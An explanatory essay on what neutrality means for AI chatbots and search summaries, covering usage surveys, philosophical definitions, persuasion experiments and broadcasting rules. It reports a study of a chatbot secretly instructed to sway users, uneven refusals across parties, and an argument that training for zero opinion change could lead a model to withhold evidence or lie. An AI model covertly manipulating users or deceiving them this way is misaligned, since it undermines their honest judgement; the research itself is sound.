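# Neutrality in AI systems that answer, summarise and recommend: what it can mean and who should decide

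## What choices does an AI system make when it answers, summarises or recommends?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce language in reply to a prompt. Companies have built them into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, into search engines, and into the websites of banks, hospitals and public agencies. People ask these systems for facts, summaries and advice. Because a handful of models now serve a very large public, many parties want the replies to be neutral. The US government demands neutrality in an executive order on the models it buys, companies promise it for their own products, and users complain when they think a reply lacks it. These parties often mean different things by "neutrality".

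Four parties influence any reply. The vendor builds the model or sells access to it. The deployer, such as a bank or city agency, uses the model in its own service. OpenAI and Google fill both roles when people use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The user types the question, and publishers supply the web pages that the system draws on.

### How many people use AI for news, politics and advice

Most Americans now see AI-written answers without looking for them, because search engines place a summary above the ordinary results. In an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 77% of adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% said they do so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

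People have to choose to open a chatbot, and about half of US adults (49%) did so in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The survey found that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all of those who take health questions to a chatbot find the information helpful.

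A small but growing share of people get news from AI chatbots. In August 2026, 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Across the countries in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use rose from 7% to 10%, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

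Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for political information vary, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots in October 2026 for information about that year's elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall estimates that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which suggests that well over a fifth sometimes do.

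Asking a chatbot for help with a vote is rarer. Of the 8% in Pew's survey who use chatbots for election information, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey. That is roughly 3% of all adults. In addition, 63% of people told Verasight they would not be comfortable using a chatbot that way. So anyone who worries about slant, or how far readers see an answer as favouring one side, should probably worry about search summaries at least as much as about chatbots.

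### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot that can search the web, "Should my city adopt rent control?" Rent control legally limits how much rent landlords may charge or how fast they may raise it. People disagree about the evidence on how it affects rents, new building and how long tenants stay. They also disagree about whose interests should count more, those of current tenants or those of people looking for a flat.

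The vendor makes the first choices long before anyone asks a question, when it decides which text to collect for training, what to filter out and how heavily to weight the rest. If the collection has many economists' columns and few tenants' accounts, the system will produce some arguments more readily than others, even if nobody at the vendor intended it. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes the left lean of mainstream chatbots partly to the large share of training text that comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. This is more a plausible guess than a finding, because the researchers tested what chatbots said and did not vary the training data.

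In the next stage, people or another AI model rate sample replies, and the vendor adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. The vendor also writes the raters' guidelines. The tenant will get both sides of a policy dispute if the guidelines reward replies that lay them out, but may get a direct verdict if the guidelines reward that instead.

Vendors can also change a finished model quickly. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix. The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning birth rates too low to keep the population steady. Brookings says the most likely cause of Grok's rightward shift is fine-tuning, a later round of training. Grok moved right on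 one political quiz but still landed left of centre on another, so changing one answer is evidently much easier than changing a model's whole outlook.

An overnight change could also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor or deployer gives the model. The user usually cannot see these instructions, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they caused the change. A city housing department might instruct its chatbot to explain existing programmes and avoid ballot measures. A landlords' association could instruct the same model to stress the effects on housing supply. The tenant would get two quite different replies and have no way of knowing why.

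The system may then search the web or answer without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 logged answers from search-enabled models in spring 2025. According to the logs, 34% of answers from Gemini and 24% from OpenAI's GPT-4o used no web pages, only what the models had learned in training.

When the system does search, the vendor's retrieval software determines which pages the answer draws on. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to three Google products in December 2025: ordinary search results, the AI Overviews that appear above them, and a Gemini model. They measured the overlap between two source lists by dividing the number of shared pages by the total number of distinct pages. The overlap averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results,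 and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Even within one company, the tenant's answer could rest on mostly different pages depending on which product the tenant used.

Publishers have some influence over which sources an AI system uses. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, among them the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, that Gemini never cited. All of them use Google's crawler setting to keep their pages out of Gemini. If the best reporting on the city's rents is on such a site, Gemini's answer will leave it out. Users also influence the choice of sources, mostly by accident. Adding a question mark, or typing "what's" for "what is", changed the sources behind AI Overviews far more than it changed ordinary search results, and when the sources changed, the text of the summary tended to change too.

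AI systems often leave out an obvious authority when they retrieve sources. States United, a US democracy organisation, collected nearly 1,000 AI responses to election questions in six states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's own election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Rent control has no equivalent official source, so the choice of sources matters more there.

The model composes a few paragraphs from all this material, and it has to choose whether to mention first the tenants who stay in their homes or the landlords who stop renting. Its choice of words also matters, since "tenant protections" and "price controls" can describe the same law. The opening line matters most to a hurried reader. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate-style questions opened with an affirmative or negative reply, against 5.6% of Gemini's responses. Both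 products were given the same questions, so the gap must come from how Google built them.

The system may also decline to answer. When the Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini consistently refused to pick answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked one, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often. Most of the others refused at first but answered after one or two more prompts. A quiz that asks a chatbot for its own preferences is an odd test, and a chatbot that refuses it might still discuss rent control at length. But refusing also has consequences, because it leaves the tenant with whatever view they already held.

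The last choice is how far to personalise answers. A vendor can let the system draw on earlier conversations, so a user who complained about a landlord last week may get a different emphasis from one who asked about buying a flat to let. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Grossman and colleagues found that moving a search from New Jersey to Texas hardly changed the sources of AI Overviews, while switching from phone to desktop changed them noticeably, but they did not test long personal histories. The Brookings team switched off chatbots' memory where it could, so its results describe the default answer, which a system gives when neither user nor deployer has asked for a particular viewpoint. A user with a year of saved conversations may get a different answer.

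### Answering, summarising and recommending

The tenant could have asked for an answer, a summary or a recommendation. "What does rent control do?" calls for an answer, and the system selects claims from everything it can draw on. "Summarise the council's report on rent control" calls for a selection from a given source. This is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can compare the summary with the report to see what is missing. "How should I vote on the rent control measure?" calls for a recommendation, and the system selects an action. Facts alone cannot settle which action to recommend, because the choice also depends on a goal, and the system has to assume one if the tenant doesn't state it. In practice the three overlap. An AI Overview that opens with "yes" and then condenses six web pages answers, summarises and recommends in one paragraph.

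Answers, summaries and recommendations all give the user less to compare than a list of links does. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes an ordinary search engine as returning about ten pages, ranked mainly by relevance and the authority of the source. That ranking involves many choices, so it is not a neutral baseline, but the user can see headlines from several publishers and notice when they disagree.

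People click on search results less often when the page includes an AI summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview about 1% of the time. The gap between pages with and without an Overview remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query. But the study was observational, so part of the gap may reflect questions that a short summary fully answers.

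Recommendations further narrow what users see. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares Google with four AI systems on 1,000 questions of the "top 10 most reliable smartphones" kind, and reports that the AI systems cited largely different websites from Google's. Some of its other prompts asked the systems to choose between two famous brands and reply with one name, which leaves the user nothing to compare.

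In an experiment that points the other way, the *Washington Post* randomly gave some readers who searched its site in late 2024 an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of those readers and finds that the AI answers made collective attention more diverse and raised the consumption of shared information. AI answers can evidently lead people to articles they would have missed. But every article came from one newspaper, which had already chosen what to publish, so the result may not apply to a tenant searching the open web.

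### Who can see the choices

The vendor can make changes at all of these points. A deployer that rents a model usually works with the system prompt and the sources, which may give it less control than it hopes. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, offers a chatbot called Truth Search that runs on Perplexity's answer engine. Brookings found that the main visible adjustment was in the citations, which came from a handful of conservative outlets. The answers still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

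Users see the least of these choices, because training data, rating guidelines and system prompts mostly stay out of view, and citations are a poor guide to what a system has read. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. Perplexity's models read about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it read, but the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to match the citations. Vendors have since replaced those models, but outsiders still depend on what vendors disclose. A user can put the same question to two chatbots and learn that they differ, but not why. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), wants companies to make clear which values their systems currently carry, so that people understand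 what kind of tool they are using.

The tenant would learn from disclosure what the vendor and the deployer chose, but not whether those choices were fair. Judging that requires a standard of neutrality for the training data, the instructions, the sources, the opening line and the decision to refuse. Someone must also have the right to set that standard, whether that is the company that built the model, the government that buys it, a regulator, a profession, the public or the tenant who asked.

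## What can neutrality mean, and can any system have it?

Philosophers worked out most of the meanings of neutrality while arguing about governments. Since the 1970s many liberal thinkers have held that a state should not take sides between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", meaning their views of how people ought to live. The philosophers' definitions carry over to chatbots fairly well, even though an AI vendor, unlike a state, cannot tax or jail anyone and its users can leave. Different definitions often require different replies to the same question.

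A contested question is one on which informed people differ because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. Whether to abolish the death penalty is an example. People disagree about whether executions deter murder and how often courts sentence innocent people to death. They also disagree about whether some crimes deserve death whatever the statistics show.

### Intentions, effects and treatment

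The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is a whole outlook on life and right and wrong, such as a religion. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), divides this neutrality of intention into neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. A state breaks the first when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful, and the second when its fundamental reason for the policy is a judgement about that conception's worth.

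A vendor would break neutrality of aim if it told its model to dwell on wrongful convictions so that more users turn against executions. It would break neutrality of justification if it wrote any rule for the model because its staff think executions are wrong. A vendor that does neither meets both standards, even if its model's answers lean heavily one way because of its training text.

Patten thinks this standard is too permissive. Suppose legislators give one church official status because they expect a state tied to the majority's religion to govern more effectively, and they have no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. Their intentions count as neutral, yet most people would call the policy biased. Similarly, a vendor could make its model argue for abolishing the death penalty purely to please regulators in a country without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism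 in Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests that defenders of neutrality can fix the definition by adding that a state must not pursue a neutral end by favouring one conception over others.

A chatbot would have neutrality of effect if, after people read its answer, neither abolition nor retention had gained support relative to the other. Almost nothing meets this standard. Patten borrows an argument from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) that even basic freedoms have unequal effects, because dull and unpopular ways of life do worse once people may choose how to live. Liberals do not think the state owes those ways of life compensation. Most defenders of neutrality mention effects only to set them aside, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

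Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each group, whatever the results. In his example, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball, while the few who want cricket cannot raise a team. The results are very unequal, but the town has given both groups the same right to the field. A chatbot would meet this standard if it wrote equally careful essays for a user who wanted the best case for abolition and a user who wanted the best case for retention, even if one essay persuaded more people.

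Patten describes several ways for a state to treat people equally. It can stay out of a matter, as when it separates itself from the church. It can provide things nearly everyone uses, such as a fire service. Or it can support each group separately, building a skating rink for some residents and a skateboard park for others. A chatbot could likewise decline to take a side on the death penalty, supply facts that both sides need, or write each side's case on request.

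Equal treatment and equal effect can easily conflict. Suppose 100 undecided people read an even-handed answer, and afterwards 60 favour abolition and 40 favour retention. The vendor has treated the two sides equally, but the effect is unequal. It could equalise the effect only by weakening the case for abolition or padding the case for retention, which would be unequal treatment, so no vendor can promise both.

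### Refusal, equal space, the user's values and mediation

Refusing to discuss a topic such as the death penalty is neutral only if the system refuses evenly across sides. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the good and bad effects of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the bad effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about Trump's. The pattern reversed for good effects, where they refused 15.8% of questions about Biden's policies and 21.0% of those about Trump's.

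Giving each side equal space is easy to check, since anyone can count the words, but someone has to list the sides first. Some people would keep the death penalty only for terrorism, and others would halt executions without repealing the law, so an answer split evenly between "abolish" and "keep" leaves them out. When the evidence clearly supports one answer, equal space creates false balance by making the sides look equally well supported.

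A system could instead reason from each user's own values. If two users asked whether the death penalty is justified, one believing that murderers deserve to die and the other that the state may never kill, the system would give them opposite conclusions. It would not rank either user's values above the other's, but a system that gave each view equal space would give both users the same text.

Professional mediators use another approach, "multi-partiality", which Stray (2025) recommends for chatbots in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. One mediator Stray quotes describes it as favouring everybody equally, whereas impartiality means favouring nobody. Asked about the death penalty, a chatbot would put each side's case as well as that side's supporters could, and those supporters would judge whether it had succeeded. Stray turns this into a measurable standard called "maximum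 equal approval", under which an answer is neutral if opposing groups approve of it equally and as highly as possible.

Multi-partiality rests on respect for the people who hold the views, and someone can accept it while thinking one of the views is wrong. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* similarly argues that what matters for governments is neutrality between persons. Respect for people seems a better foundation than giving each view equal space. A supporter of the death penalty may prefer three sentences that state the case for it properly to three paragraphs that miss the point.

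### How far chatbots move people

Neutrality of effect has the practical advantage that researchers can test it, by measuring what people think before and after they talk with a chatbot. Potter and colleagues did so in early 2024, when Biden was still Trump's opponent. They asked 935 registered US voters to divide 100 points between the two candidates. Then 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo.

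Biden's margin in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. About 24% of initially neutral participants moved towards Biden, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support, while Biden's supporters showed no significant change. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but Stray notes that they had told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary default answer.

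Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a comparable effect on policy views. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. The voters moved 3.5 percentage points on average towards that model's position, at least as much as professional campaign advertising moves people. Being interested in politics did not protect voters from this effect. The study also compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on separate topics cancelled out. A model could therefore look centrist overall and still move its users towards one side of a single issue, such as the death penalty.

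Both experiments put people into political conversations that they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to study ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get to know and trust it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

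Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot measure. The hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

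Lack of opportunity explains some of this gap. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic, basic income, that fits easily into talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. Even if the other 60% accounted for the whole effect, the average effect among them would be less than 0.06 standard deviations. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

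Velez and colleagues measured the large effect immediately after the conversation, so much of it may fade. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Many Americans also have no firm opinion on basic income, and people may be harder to move on the death penalty or a choice between candidates.

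Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, which seems right for deliberate, hidden campaigns. Their conclusion is less reassuring about the answers chatbots give by default, because somebody who asks a chatbot about the death penalty has already started the conversation, and chatbots persuade well in that situation. Pew's surveys suggest that people who ask chatbots such questions are a minority for now.

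Whether a model appears neutral also depends on the comparison. Velez and colleagues compared their hidden persuader with an unmodified chatbot, so their result leaves out any slant that both versions shared. Potter and colleagues compared people's views with their own earlier ones. Another researcher might compare a chatbot's users with people who had read a newspaper, and reach a different verdict on the same model.

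### Why a chatbot should sometimes change minds

A vendor might respond to these findings by training its model to have no effect on anyone's views. Stray explains that the vendor could repeat an experiment like Potter's many times, adjusting the model after each round and rewarding whatever reduced the shift in voting intentions, until a conversation with the model no longer changed how people planned to vote.

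Stray thinks this training would work but produce a bad system. The training penalises every change of mind, whatever caused it. Suppose a user supports executions because they believe executions deter murder, and asks what the research shows. If the research does not support that belief, an accurate summary might change the user's mind, and the model has learned to prevent that. It could withhold the summary, argue against it or lie. Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will also resist changes that people make.

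A shift towards Biden, or towards abolition, therefore does not show bias by itself. People may have moved because they met better arguments, which a useful source of information should allow, or because the chatbot left out important facts.

A weaker version of neutral effects, which lets people change their minds as long as the shifts in each direction cancel out, fails for the same reason. Where one side has the better evidence, the model would have to hold back some of that evidence to keep the shifts equal. Measuring effects is still useful, because if a model moves many people in one direction, an auditor has good reason to read the conversations and find out what moved them.

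### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral and that developers should try to approximate neutrality instead. Some of their premises are conceptual and would apply equally to a government or a newspaper. Others are technical and concern how companies currently build LLMs.

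Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt for reasons that need not be neutral. This is a good reply to the conceptual premise that neutrality is itself a commitment to values such as tolerance and civility, so that anyone who adopts it has already taken a side. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason is partial, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. A vendor can likewise stay neutral on the death penalty because it cares about its users' independence. Fisher and colleagues partly accept this near the end of their paper, where they allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

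They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a position like any other. They cite *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), which makes the point with a numerical example. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can supply 1 unit, which is 5 away from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that citizen, and no other number is equally far from all three. With millions of citizens, an equidistant point almost certainly does not exist.

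The arithmetic works because the state has to supply a single amount. Avigail Ferdman, in an essay for *Methods in Normative Political Theory/Philosophy* (2017), argues that neutrality is feasible only in areas of policy where rival options can coexist. With the death penalty, the options exclude each other, because a country must either have it or not. A chatbot can describe three positions in one reply, so it does not have to find a midpoint. Iwasa's problem returns when the user insists on a single verdict, and to some extent when the chatbot chooses which position to describe first.

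A further premise is that doing nothing helps the stronger side. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Iwasa defends, discusses a father with two quarrelling children. If the father stays out, the older and stronger child will win. Fisher and colleagues take cases like this to show that neutrality through inaction is impossible, but Raz concluded that the father is neutral and unfair to the weaker child. On that reading, the example is a reason to doubt that a chatbot should always refuse, but it does not show that a refusing chatbot has taken sides.

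The last conceptual premise is that nobody can confirm neutrality, because nobody can fully foresee an action's consequences or see into a decision-maker's mind. But a system could be neutral even if outsiders cannot verify it. Effects are also easier to check for chatbots than for governments, since researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots but not to constitutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how some philosophers stopped judging officials' aims, because those are hidden, and instead judged the justifications that officials give in public. AI vendors can also publish justifications for their decisions.

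The technical premises are that slanted text and slanted human ratings produce slanted models, and that LLMs choose their words partly by chance, so a model could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a one-sided answer. Both premises are true, but they show only that neutrality is hard to engineer. Potter and colleagues ran 100 mock votes on each model. The base version of Mixtral, which Mistral had not yet trained to follow instructions, chose Trump 53 times, and the finished version never did. If later training can move a model that far in one direction, vendors can presumably move it back. The technical premises also add nothing to the conceptual ones, because saying that a model falls short of neutrality assumes that there is such a thing as neutrality.

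### Eight approximations and what they cost

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four apply to a single output, three to one system's behaviour across many questions, and one to the "ecosystem" of all the AI systems people use. The table applies each to the death penalty question.

| Level | Technique | On the death penalty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The system declines to discuss it | Users get no help, and uneven refusals create a slant |
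| Output | Avoidance | It lists the countries that carry out executions and stops there | The reply frustrates users, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, answers grow long, and weak views may look strong |
| Output | Output transparency | It argues for one side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant remains, and models are poor judges of their own slant |
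| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | It cannot adapt to what a user wants |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It argues from the user's own values | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The vendor publishes its system prompt and the results of bias tests | Users can be swayed even by a slant they know about |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Some systems favour abolition and others retention | Users face contradictory answers, and some systems may spread falsehoods |

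Fisher and colleagues score the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none has all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only the user's control, but it guarantees little. They formally define it as output that stays roughly the same whatever information the system has about the user, so a chatbot that argued to everyone for abolishing the death penalty would qualify. Neutrality through diversity requires only that the variance of answers across systems exceed some threshold. Nine chatbots that mildly favoured abolition and one that strongly supported the death penalty could meet that requirement, though few people would call the result balanced.

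Some of the techniques also cannot be used together. For example, a vendor cannot give everyone the same answer and also tailor answers to each user's values. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a decision tree to pick a technique for each kind of question. The tree is easy to explain to the public, but whoever designs it makes the contested decisions in advance.

To see how models behaved in early 2025, the researchers sent several thousand prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. On political opinions, they wanted a model to give several views or label its slant. GPT-4o gave several views 99.3% of the time. Llama took a side without saying so in 8.1% of its answers, and R1 did so in 20.8%. On practical questions about voting, they wanted a direct reply, which GPT-4o gave 88.6% of the time. GPT-4o refused all the harmful questions, while R1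 engaged with 83% of them.

Vendors have since replaced these models. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and when two people checked a sample, agreement was 75%. The researchers' choice of correct behaviour is also open to dispute. They wanted plain answers on the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so Claude fell short on the 68.8% of those questions where it offered several perspectives. Opponents of the death penalty often appeal to the right to life, which is in the Declaration. A question about the death penalty could therefore call for a plain answer or for several views, depending on how the researchers categorised it.

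### Impossible, or a matter of degree?

Fisher and colleagues defend approximating neutrality by quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality. Raz's heading for the argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". The word "strict" leaves some room for degrees, but the argument itself is a problem for anyone who wants to approximate neutrality.

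Raz argues that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline one chooses, and that reason gives no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. In his example, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay has no dealings with either but could export something that one side badly lacks. If withholding the goods hinders that side, Uruguay has to start shipping them to be neutral. Yet in the ordinary sense of the word, starting to ship them would end its neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replies that the two sides' rational expectations about foreign supplies settle the matter. Iwasa answers that expectations vary with people's assumptions.

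If Raz is right, neither "neutral" nor "nearly neutral" means anything until somebody fixes a baseline, and Fisher and colleagues cannot measure how close a model comes to neutrality without one. Once the baseline is fixed, neutrality can be a matter of degree. If the baseline is what users thought beforehand, a model that shifts opinion by 1 point is closer to neutral in effect than a model that shifts it by 21. Sadurski's answer may even work better for chatbots than for wars, because a vendor can publish how its chatbot will handle contested questions, and users can then base their expectations on that.

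So the impossibility argument shows that no system can be neutral in every sense, from every baseline and towards every view, but hardly anyone defends neutrality of that kind. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, calls neutrality an ideal that can guide what states do even though no state fully realises it, and says it applies only within a range of views. Patten likewise sees neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh, and he excludes outlooks that would deny other people the freedom to live by their own. *The political implications of state neutrality as a range concept*, a response to Balint, finds his rebuttal of neutrality's critics convincing. But somebody has to set the range of views on grounds other than neutrality. For example, a chatbot that gives a fair hearing to both keeping and abolishing the death penalty will presumably not do the same for lynching.

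Somebody also has to choose among the meanings. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions at once. If so, a system can do well on one and badly on another. The reference entry *Neutrality, Political* holds that the choice between neutral reasons and neutral effects must reflect the values that make neutrality worth having. For example, a vendor that wants people to make up their own minds about the death penalty has a reason to present each side at its strongest and accept that some readers will change their views, while one that mainly wants to avoid complaints has a reason to refuse to answer.

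## When should an AI system give a plain answer instead of several views?

Whatever definition of neutrality a vendor adopts, it must still decide which questions to apply it to. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Adolf Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the verdict to the individual. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Google quickly fixed the answer. The original reply was neutral by some definitions, since it took no side and treated both men alike. It was still a bad answer, an example of false balance, because the question is settled, meaning that the evidence supports one answer well enough to state it plainly.

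Applying any definition of neutrality requires first deciding which questions are settled and which are contested. A system that gave each view equal space would devote half of every answer about the shape of the earth to the flat-earth view. Balanced approval, a later name for maximum equal approval, requires a list of the groups. Stray would count only positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and calls this choice perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sorts people by their position on each issue as well as by party, but somebody still has to decide which positions count.

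People also disagree about which questions should get a plain answer. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a test of how models judge values in different languages, has labellers determine the scope of each issue and then mark it as "consensus" or "pluralism". Its examples of consensus include anti-terrorism and "locally recognized historical conclusions". But governments disagree about which groups are terrorists, and neighbouring countries often recognise different histories. A model that treated locally recognised conclusions as consensus could call the killings of Armenians in 1915 a genocide in Armenian and avoid the word in Turkish.

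### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued for more than twenty years about when to state something plainly and when to present several views. Under the original neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to write text that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept. The aim was to satisfy people who are "essentially rational", even if some ideologues would never accept the text.

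Wikipedia's current policy relies on due weight, which means giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, offered a rule of thumb in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view with almost no supporters belongs only in an article about that view. Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat earth, which has its own article. Due weight has an advantage over simply sorting questions into settled and contested, because a minority view can get one sentence instead of half the page or nothing.

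In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects that editors who decide which views are "significant" and which sources are "reliable" have already chosen which views prevail. One of his examples is the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which editors at first banned or labelled a conspiracy theory. In June 2025 the article on the virus's origin still dismissed the theory as unsupported by evidence, although Sanger says mainstream scientists by then thought it highly plausible but unproven.

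The example shows that due weight works only as well as the list of sources and the editors' willingness to revise their verdicts. An AI model may also have learned an outdated consensus from old text. Sanger proposes taking no side on divisive topics, even when one side dominates academia, but editors would still have to decide which views to include. He accepts that an encyclopedia cannot represent every view, because the world has too many cranks. If editors instead gave each view space according to how many people believe it, they would have to present evolution as contested wherever enough people reject it.

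The regulator Ofcom enforces a rule of "due impartiality" on British broadcasters. Ofcom's *Due impartiality and due accuracy and undue prominence of views and opinions* defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time or include every argument. In a 2023 letter to the *Daily Telegraph*, Ofcom said the rule does not mean being "neutral".

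Ofcom's code separates the decision to apply special rules to an issue from the decision about how much weight to give each view, and a chatbot could do the same. The special rules apply when politicians, industry or the media are debating an issue, whatever the evidence on it. On major controversies, broadcasters must then include a wide range of significant views, but they must give each view due weight and must not misrepresent facts. Politicians can therefore bring a scientific question under the rules by arguing about it, but this doesn't oblige a broadcaster to treat a false claim as equal to a true one.

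Some questions of value count as settled too. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator's code to make clear that due impartiality does not demand "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". A broadcaster could treat the right to vote as a good thing without finding someone to oppose it.

The BBC took years to apply these ideas to climate change. A 2011 review recommended that its journalists spend less effort presenting both sides of scientific questions and more presenting the consensus accurately, according to Ghose's *Report Faults BBC Science Coverage*. In 2017 a BBC radio interviewer still failed to challenge the former finance minister Nigel Lawson's claim that global temperatures had not risen over the previous decade. The BBC apologised and issued new guidance in 2018. Stratton Craig's *Bias and balance in the age of mistrust* quotes the BBC's admission that "we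 get it wrong on climate change too often". The guidance told journalists that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, though they could still include sceptics. Many policy questions remain open to debate, such as whether to tax carbon or how fast to close coal plants.

Many political disputes, including Brexit, mix a fairly settled factual claim with an open question of value. *Can the news ever be impartial?*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the BBC gave the impression that both sides had sound economic reasons, when very few economists thought leaving the European Union would help the economy. If that is right, the BBC should have reported the economists' view plainly. It could still have treated the vote as open, because a voter might accept a lower income for more national control over laws and immigration.

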